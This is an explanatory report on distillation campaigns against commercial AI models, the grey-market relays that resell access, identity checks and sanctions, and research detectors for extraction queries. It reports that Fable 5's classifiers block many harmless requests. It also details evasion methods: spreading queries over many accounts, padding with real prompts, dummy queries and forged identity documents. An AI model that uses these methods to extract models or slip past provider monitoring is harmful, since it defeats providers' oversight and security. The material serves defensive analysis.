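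Relays make it even harder to trace accounts to customers. A relay forwards other people's requests through accounts it controls. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that links such accounts has found the relay's operator, but it may still not know which customer sent which request.

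Anthropic used other clues to identify the companies. It says that request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

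### Bans and replacements

Banning an account stops a campaign only if the attacker can't replace it. After Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. If each account cost $5, an invented price, the ban would have destroyed nearly $25,000 worth of accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that replacements appeared within hours in the earlier campaigns.

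The September report describes a similar return in a case unrelated to distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while its users still reached Claude through other companies.

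Banning accounts one at a time is especially weak. The operator can replace each account from a reserve and may learn what leads to a ban by comparing the accounts that survive with those that don't. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation before acting, so that it can act against the whole operation. The attacker then loses more at once, but can keep collecting answers during the investigation. If each account sends 860 queries a day, 3,500 accounts collect about 21 million answers in each extra week of investigation.

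Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. Most honest customers never face this check, so it can be stricter than one required of everyone at sign-up. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that middlemen in the grey market for access still get around such checks by supplying forged documents and, where those fail, recruiting people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Recruiting a person for an account costs far more than getting an email address, but the expense may be small for a large company.

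Because new accounts are so cheap compared with a leading model, Just Security argues for penalizing the companies behind them, first with trade restrictions and then with sanctions in stages. Companies can evade these measures in a similar way. Just Security cites findings by the research firm Kharon that Chinese technology companies on US trade blacklists set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries was meant to prevent this, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

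Uren doubts that the United States has enough leverage for such measures. In June 2026, the US government refrained from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### What providers gain by sharing data

Providers that share data can detect campaigns that each would see only in part. Sharing can also make an identity exposed by one provider useless at the others.

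A simple model shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose an attacker uses the same card and identity papers at m providers, and each provider independently has a chance h of catching them on any given day. If the providers don't tell each other whom they catch, each account lasts about 1/h days on average. If the first provider to catch the attacker immediately tells the rest, all the accounts close after about 1/(mh) days. With four providers and a 5% daily chance of detection, the average life of an account falls from 20 days to about five, so the attacker gets about a quarter as many answers from each identity.

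The gain disappears if the attacker uses fresh details at every provider, although the attacker must then pay for separate identities at each one. Shared data about networks and traffic patterns may still help. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a customer whom one provider wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model on the same day.

Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and used reports from partners to confirm some of its attributions in February. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, set out plans to share information about distillation attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the companies compete with one another, and payment and network records contain personal data.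 SecureWorld notes that the US agencies have called for wider sharing without saying who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

### The US agencies' advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI made that call in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

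Much of the advisory describes ways around limits on single accounts. The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that offer many models through one service, and grey-market relays, with software that switched routes when one was blocked. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and checked answers for signs that a provider had deliberately made them worse. SecureWorld's account adds that some of the companies' systems automatically stripped identifying data from requests.

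Besides sharing data, the agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, prompts and networks, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Their advisory suggests watching accounts for heavy use relative to the subscription, maximum use from the first day, and traffic on the scale of a large business. One person's use usually stops for sleep and weekends, so constant use near the limit of a flat monthly plan suggests that a program or several people are using the account. However, a new customer moving an existing product to the service might also reach maximum use on the first day.

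Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. Later versions of V3 could have used the newer models, but the original R1, which attracted so much attention for its reported low cost, could not have.

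The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But at the price assumed earlier, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost at most $95,000, less than 2% of the published figure. The agencies' point is stronger if DeepSeek collected far more from all providers together, or if "true cost" includes what the American companies spent on building the models that gave the answers.

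### The replies and the evidence

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) also had no reply from the company for their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. In its September report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude to use in training.

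The Chinese government has answered more fully. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 model to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual basis. It argued that Chinese companies release models at nearly the same time as American ones and already lead in some abilities. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. After the September advisory, it again called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

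CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, translated the July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and included a note on the tension in the ministry's position. The ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models but argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second makes the first less likely.

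Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence and describes the kinds of data it relied on, but has not published the records. For some other cases, the September report lists internet domains and network addresses that other companies can look for, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

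Other companies have reported similar findings. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs for distillation. Just Security also cites observations by Google and, from 2024, by Microsoft. Google and OpenAI have much the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but agreement among several companies with separate records makes a simple mistake by Anthropic less likely. The advisory's claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns has less support, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence for it.

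Even accurate counts would not measure how much the companies gained, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Moonshot's relayed requests served paying customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept at least some of them. Anthropic also attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, and most of them were used to clean up data that Zhipu had already collected.

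Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of these companies depend "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Anthropic adds that distillation brought large gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on which ability is copied and how skilled the copying company is.

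The ministry's argument from release dates is weak, since MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its queries to a new Claude model. Its argument about areas where Chinese models lead is stronger, because a model trained only to imitate another would rarely surpass it. But a company could distil some abilities and develop others itself.

Kimi K3 shows how both could be true. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks may be enough to teach a nearly finished model to imitate good answers, but it is very little time to train a leading model from scratch. Moonshot must have done most of the earlier training without Fable 5, though it could have used answers from older American models.

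Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If providers cut off access, a slowdown at the accused companies would be better evidence that they depend on distillation than any count of exchanges. Anthropic's figures suggest that providers are not close to cutting off access. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months, more than nine times the total it had reported in February for three other companies, although better detection may account for part of the increase.

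## Tiers, regions and resale: gaps between the ways in

A party that needs many accounts can also choose which kind to open. Providers sell the same model through several channels, at different prices and with different checks. A campaign or a reseller will tend to use whichever channel provides the answers it wants at the lowest price.

### Six ways to reach a model

| Way in | Payment | What the provider mostly relies on |
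|---|---|---|
| Free use | None | Small allowance, email or phone check |
| Subscription | Flat monthly price | Payment card, usage limits over hours or weeks |
| Metered API | Price per token | Payment record, rate limits |
| Enterprise contract | Negotiated | A named company that has signed |
| Cloud company | Usually a price per token, on the cloud bill | The cloud company's checks on its own customers |
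| Vetted access | Usually a price per token | A review of the organisation and its purpose |

Metered prices vary widely between models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 and $0.50. A reseller who charges for Fable 5 but delivers Haiku 5.5 could therefore keep almost the whole price.

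When OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025, customers had to show a government-issued ID to use certain advanced models, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may also ask a business for registration documents. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

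Anthropic excludes whole countries, including China. Companies from those countries kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever those organisations operate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, this could affect Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The rule gave Anthropic grounds to refuse them, but it did not stop the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked operators the following spring, because they used fraudulent accounts.

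The strictest tier is for abilities that a provider considers too dangerous to sell openly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. In June it released one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that can block a request. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer most blocked requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which doesn't have these classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

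This design lets most customers use a powerful model without a review. But since both products run on the same model, someone who stole a vetted organisation's login could get answers that Fable 5 would refuse. The protection depends partly on how well each partner guards its accounts. Independent security researchers outside the programme also lose some legitimate uses, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests.

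### A flat price beside a metered one

A subscription costs the same however much of its allowance the customer uses. Most customers use only part of it, so a provider can offer an allowance that would cost far more at metered prices. In June 2026 the top version of Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200 a month, and Rocky (2026) relayed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that its full allowance was worth about $8,000 at API prices. The equivalent ChatGPT plan, also $200, was worth up to about $14,000. Anthropic now sells Max for $100 a month, with a larger Ultra plan above it.

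The table compares the cost of $8,000 worth of Claude usage by different routes. At Fable 5's published price, $8,000 buys 160 million output tokens. The relay price comes from Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, which found resellers charging as little as a tenth of the official rate.

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| Metered API | $8,000 |
| Metered API, batch jobs | $4,000 |
| Relay at a tenth of the official price | $800 |
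| Subscription, fully used | $200 |

A relay operator who bought one such subscription for $200 and sold the whole allowance at a tenth of the official price would take in $800 and make $600 before other costs. Selling a quarter of the allowance would cover the subscription. If customers used the allowance evenly over the month, the operator would lose money only if Anthropic closed the account within about seven and a half days.

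Anthropic could also make this kind of resale unprofitable by shrinking the allowance. An operator who resells at a tenth of the official price makes money only if the allowance is worth more than ten times the subscription price. Cutting the allowance from $8,000 to $2,000 would remove the profit, but the heaviest honest users would lose three-quarters of the usage they had paid for.

Instead, Anthropic restricted what subscribers could connect to their plans. From 4 April 2026, subscribers had to pay separately to run Claude in outside agent programs, which can work around the clock, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the cost increase at up to 50 times for some users, close to the fortyfold gap between $200 and $8,000. Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers for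 Fable 5 by usage after an introductory period that ended on 7 July.

Such restrictions affect honest customers as well as resellers. Google banned some paying subscribers for using outside agent programs, according to *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a complaint on its developer forum. The customer who posted it argued that large-scale abusers would open disposable free accounts, and asked Google to slow heavy users down instead of banning them. That would be fairer to customers who misunderstood the rules, but it would leave resellers' accounts open.

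### Free credits, cloud sellers and stolen keys

Free credits attract resellers for the same reason, but each account yields much less. Qian reports that some resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 starting credit. At a tenth of the official price, that credit sells for 50 cents, so each account must cost less than that to open for the scheme to be profitable. Even a cheap additional check could make it unprofitable. Discounts for universities or companies are worth more to a reseller because one successful application may cover a lot of usage.

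A gap between sellers arises when a cloud company checks customers less strictly than the developer does. Suppose it costs an attacker $30 to get past the developer's checks and $5 to get past the cloud company's. The attacker would pay $5 even if the developer made its checks ten times as expensive to pass. If the cloud company matched the developer's checks, the attacker's cost would rise to $30.

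OpenAI partly deals with this by warning customers that approval for one product or access path may not apply to another. Where it doesn't, an attacker who passes an easy check can't use that approval to get a more restricted product. Separate approvals don't help if another company sells the same product with weaker checks.

Stolen credentials give a thief whatever access the victim had. The victim may have already passed an identity check and built up a good payment record, so a stricter check at sign-up would not keep the thief out. The victim may also have to pay or dispute the bill. Some resellers open new accounts with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how much of the resold access comes from these accounts.

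### Transfer stations

Chinese developers use the term "transfer stations" for relays that sell access to foreign models. Customers in China pay in yuan through a local payment app and don't need a foreign bank card or phone number.

Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Some register accounts, rent out phone numbers for sign-up checks or handle overseas payments. Others study Anthropic's software to learn how it detects abuse. The relay operator buys from these suppliers, and others may then resell the access. Banning one operator's accounts leaves the suppliers and customers in place, so another operator can start quickly.

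A common price is one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Splitting subscriptions among several customers could alone explain that price. Relays can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the customer chose, or earn more by selling records of the exchanges. Several Chinese developers told Qian that most of the profit comes from the records, but Qian could not verify how widely operators sell them or to whom. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic's accusation that SenseTime bought such records makes the trade more plausible but does not show how large it is.

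Many customers don't want to copy a model. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Their demand supports the relays that distillation campaigns also use. Uren expects this market to adapt to any US restriction short of an outright ban, because so many people will pay for access.

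Transfer stations also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that most operate without doing so and that Beijing has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models. Larger operators run more risk, which may help explain why there are so many small ones.

### What unofficial sellers deliver

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether relays supply the models they advertise. They use the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access in restricted regions on its own credentials and doesn't disclose where it sends requests. They checked the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used a language model's API used a shadow API. They then searched other code for the same web addresses and found 17 shadow APIs used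 in 187 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

From September to December 2025, the researchers sent the same questions to the official APIs and to three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, making 24 combinations, and repeated each performance test three times. The questions covered competition mathematics and advanced science, and three of the models were also tested on medicine and law.

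They checked which model was answering in two ways. To fingerprint the model, they sent the service specially designed questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. They then used a statistical test to check whether the service's answers could plausibly have come from the official model.

| Result | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy lost, mathematics and science | 9.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.5 points |
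| Average accuracy lost, medicine and law | 17.0 points | 15.7 points | 14.8 points |
| Fingerprint matched a different model | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Statistical test found a difference | 19 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 14 of 22 |

Errors in the methods can't explain most of these differences. Zhang and colleagues first tested both methods on services they had built themselves, where they knew which model was answering. The fingerprint flagged an honest service 3% of the time, and the statistical test about 5% of the time. At those rates, honest services would have produced about one fingerprint mismatch and three statistical differences, but the study found 11 mismatches and 40 differences.

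A mismatch doesn't always mean the customer got a worse model. In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised. In one of these, Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and apparently supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a fifth case, the fingerprint matched a different version of the same DeepSeek model, and in the other six it matched weaker models. Service H's GPT-4o-mini, for example, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

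Two of those six are doubtful. Services A and E both advertised GPT-5, and the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model with only nine billion parameters. But they scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics, which would be surprising for such a small model. Fingerprinting can only match a service to models in its reference collection, so the services may have used a stronger model missing from it. They may also have sent only some requests to a substitute.

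Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy, and its drop is the hardest to explain. It answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three services. Qian and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cite this drop when discussing substituted models, yet the fingerprint matched the advertised model in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. The three scores were nearly identical, so the services may also have shared a supplier or a software fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for most of the average loss of accuracy in medicine and law.

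The study covers only a few services, and each could change suppliers from one day to the next. Qian's article says the researchers audited all 17 services, but they measured answers from only three. The results are good evidence that buyers can't rely on the advertised model name, but weaker evidence of how often relays across the market substitute models.

### What buyers risk

A buyer usually can't tell from a few ordinary answers that a relay has substituted a weaker model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored within two points of GPT-4o-mini on science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics. A service's price bore no clear relation to how much accuracy it lost. Anthropic tells customers when it blocks a Fable 5 request and sends it to Opus 4.8, but a relay can hide that notice or make a similar switch of its own.

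Research done through a relay may describe the wrong model. In one test of resistance to harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the three services. A paper using one of those services would have made the official model look safer than it was. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating the work for 30% of the 187 papers would cost $115,000 to $140,000, though the 30% is only an illustration.

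Relay operators can also read everything that passes through their services. A programmer using a coding agent may send an employer's source code, and Qian warns that operators could use leaked data for fraud or blackmail. A low price per token may not mean a low bill, because relays that switch between accounts often lose the discount for repeated text, and the customer then pays full price for text that would otherwise be nearly free. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results, and a customer would have little hope of a refund from an anonymous operator.

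### Identity checks and their costs

In April 2026, according to Qian, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. The effect on resellers depends on how they make money. Qian cites an earlier black market in which iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If getting past Anthropic's check also cost about $30, collecting $5 credits would lose money. A reseller with a $200 subscription would break even in less than nine days, up from seven and a half. A thief using an account that had already passed the check would pay nothing extra.

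ID checks make honest users give more personal information to the provider or a verification company, which creates another collection of documents that someone could steal. The people whom resellers recruit to pass the checks may suffer more serious harm, since criminals can reuse their faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts. Asking for ID only after suspicious activity limits how much a provider collects, but resellers then face the check only once the provider has noticed them.

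Verification mistakes are hardest on small customers. OpenAI says it can't manually override a verification result or give details of a decision. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports passing the ID check in August 2025 and still being refused access. A large company could probably ask its account manager for help, but a small one may have to change supplier, as this customer planned to do.

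Even a reliable check may not verify what the law requires. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day and to cloud customers later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

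Researchers in excluded countries have no approved way to use some models, even if they are willing to identify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers sponsor academic access where export rules allow it, and that scientists in supported countries run the official queries for joint projects. They also propose a simple official service for checking which model an API supplies. This would help honest buyers avoid substitute models, but it might also make relays that supply the model they advertise more attractive.

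### Contracts and sanctions

Providers' terms forbid customers to resell access, and a provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them without going to court, but suing is harder. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) treats use of the service as agreement, but a relay's customer may never have seen the terms. The provider would also have to find the person behind a false name, often in another country. Distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes, so a provider that can't rely on its contract may have to look for an actual offence, such as the use of stolen cards.

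Proposed US sanctions could apply even without a contract with the company that extracted the data. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April 2026, would have the State Department identify foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the government would publish their names and could restrict exports to them or impose blocking sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million to carry out through 2031.

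The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged lawmakers to pass it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. A second bill, from October, would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

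The US government can put companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, without a new law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that it had not done so over distillation as of October, and Hansen was still calling for it in November. Listing could hurt a large AI company that needs American chips or investors, but it would do little to an individual running a small relay, who needs neither.

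The US government has instead restricted computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

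The same article reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence that providers can slow a competitor without new sanctions, but it comes from a single anonymous source, who did not say whether those safeguards were checks on customers or changes to the models' answers.

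## Detecting extraction from the queries themselves

An attacker may remove the payment and network traces that link its accounts, but the provider still sees every query those accounts send. Early monitors checked each account's sequence of queries for signs of extraction. Newer ones assess each query regardless of who sent it, or search for groups of accounts whose queries are suspiciously similar.

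### Watching one account

Someone who wants to copy an image classifier often has few suitable images and makes the rest artificially, typically by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) monitors queries for the resulting regularity. For each new image, it computes the distance to the nearest stored image that the same account sent and the model put in the same class. For ordinary images these distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker's artificial images produce spikes at a few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the distances follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the score is below a chosen threshold.

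With its threshold at 0.96, PRADA caught two attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 and 130 queries. Both attackers had started with 100 real images, so PRADA caught them within 30 queries of their switch to artificial ones. Another attack sent random images for its first 5,000 queries, and PRADA caught it after 5,560. Simulated honest customers caused no false alarms.

Attacks on the traffic-sign classifier were harder to detect because legitimate queries can also be closely related. A car may photograph the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The threshold that caught every attack also produced many false alarms for such a car. A lower threshold avoided the false alarms but missed one attack completely.

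An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries until the distances between queries follow a bell curve again. Juuti and colleagues found that this took three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. The smallest proportional increase was from 1,600 queries to 6,364, and the largest was from 10,000 to 109,990.

Attackers can also send natural images. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and found that PRADA's scores for these queries were only slightly lower than for honest customers'. Their detector stores the average and spread of the training images' features for each class, then measures how far an account's recent queries depart from them. If the difference is large, the service returns random labels.

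D-ADD assumes that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. Mei and colleagues argue that an attacker with plenty of suitable data could train a comparable model instead of stealing one. This argument is weaker for language models, because an attacker can have millions of realistic prompts and still lack good answers to them.

### Stored queries and split accounts

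Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, also kept a history of each account's queries, but to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person would barely notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. To find one without seeing inside the model, an attacker sends thousands of nearly identical images and watches how the label changes.

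One detector uses a neural network that maps similar-looking images to nearby points. It flags a query if the average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries is too small, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of normal images. The provider then closes the account. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, or about one every 51 queries.

Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector by disguising the queries. They changed the brightness of images, rotated them, or trained another neural network to make them look different without changing their labels. The neural network worked best, reducing the cost of the attack but not defeating the detector. It produced an adversarial example in 76% of attempts, after an average of 97 detections. If each detection costs the attacker a $5 account, the average attack costs $485.

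An attacker can avoid detection by splitting the queries across accounts and stopping each account after 50, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The disguised attack used about 13,400 queries, so it would take 268 accounts. The attacker would lose only 97 accounts by letting the provider catch it, so the detector still hinders the attack. However, an attacker who first extracts a copy of the model can prepare adversarial examples on the copy, where the provider sees no queries.

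Splitting queries across accounts is even more effective against PRADA. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 200 attack queries. PRADA detected 83% or 84% of them, depending on the attack, when they all came from one account, but none when they came from 100 accounts. With two queries per account, it never had enough distances to begin its test.

### Judging a query without knowing who sent it

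FlowGuard uses only the queries, not information about the accounts that send them. Schwarzer and colleagues designed it to protect systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, because an attacker could use a stolen copy of such a system to practise getting past it. They train a model on legitimate data to convert each input into random noise by reversible steps, which lets them calculate how probable any new input is. FlowGuard blocks inputs whose probability falls below a threshold.

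The attacks used to test FlowGuard sent artificial images from a generator trained alongside the copy of the model. FlowGuard blocked 96.5% of the queries from one attack and all of the queries from the other, whether they came from one account or 100. But it also blocked 17% of honest queries. If one query in a thousand came from an attacker, then out of 100,000 queries FlowGuard would block about 97 attack queries and nearly 17,000 honest ones.

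The experiment used ordinary photographs instead of energy-network traffic and ran each condition once. It did not test attackers who tried to make probable-looking images or who used real photographs. Against a language model, the equivalent of using real photographs would be sending real users' prompts, which a filter that judges each query alone cannot tell from honest ones.

### Finding accounts that move together

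Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026) examines what a provider can learn by comparing queries across many accounts. It uses WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treats each hashed IP address as an account, although several people may share an address and one person may use several.

Khilar designed the monitor using about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, ending in April 2024. Khilar then fixed the design and wrote down 13 predictions before the final test, which ran the monitor on 17 later weeks of messages, from May to September 2024.

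As in the per-account tests, the simulated attacker has 50 accounts with typical query volumes. Together they send about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. In a plain campaign, the queries are problems from a public mathematics dataset. In a padded campaign, half of each account's queries are real users' prompts on other subjects.

The monitor first makes a fingerprint of each account. A language model converts every query x into a list of numbers φ(x), so that queries on similar subjects get similar lists. The monitor then draws several hundred random frequencies ω and calculates for each one

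ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the account's queries. Each query contributes an arrow of length one, whose direction depends on its subject. If the account keeps returning to one subject, the arrows point roughly the same way and add up to a long one. If it asks about many subjects, they mostly cancel out. The monitor adjusts the result for the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about something popular.

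Next, the monitor measures the similarity between every pair of accounts and computes the top eigenvector of the resulting table. This eigenvector captures the strongest shared pattern and gives each account a weight. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

A two-scale score then measures how closely the group's queries cluster by broad subject and by near-identical wording, and subtracts the second measure from the first on a logarithmic scale. The score is high when a group concentrates on one subject without repeating itself. Khilar expected it to pick out generated training data because distillers often remove duplicates from such data, but the experiments contradicted that explanation. Adding rephrased copies of each problem barely weakened detection, and human-written problems triggered the monitor more often than generated ones.

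Padding with ordinary queries defeats this version because accounts that deviate more from normal traffic have more weight in the table. If half of a colluder's queries are ordinary, its deviation shrinks, and a student who asks only about chemistry can outweigh it. Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, scales every account's deviation to the same length and removes each account's comparison with itself. It also removes any drift common to the whole week. Fifty accounts that mix mathematics with other subjects still deviate in the same direction, so the hollowed version can find them. A multi-outlier version examines up to 20 groups instead of one.

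The provider sets the alarm threshold from whole weeks of past traffic, because shuffling queries among accounts to simulate normal traffic would break up the innocent groups that the monitor has to tolerate. In an early test with a target of 1% false alarms, thresholds that were set once and never updated produced alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign.

### The test on 17 unseen weeks

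The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in the main test. An alarm on a campaign or benchmark counted only if the monitor raised none on the same week's traffic without it.

| Traffic added to the week | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Padded campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real prompts, half of them on mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
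| Honest benchmark from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
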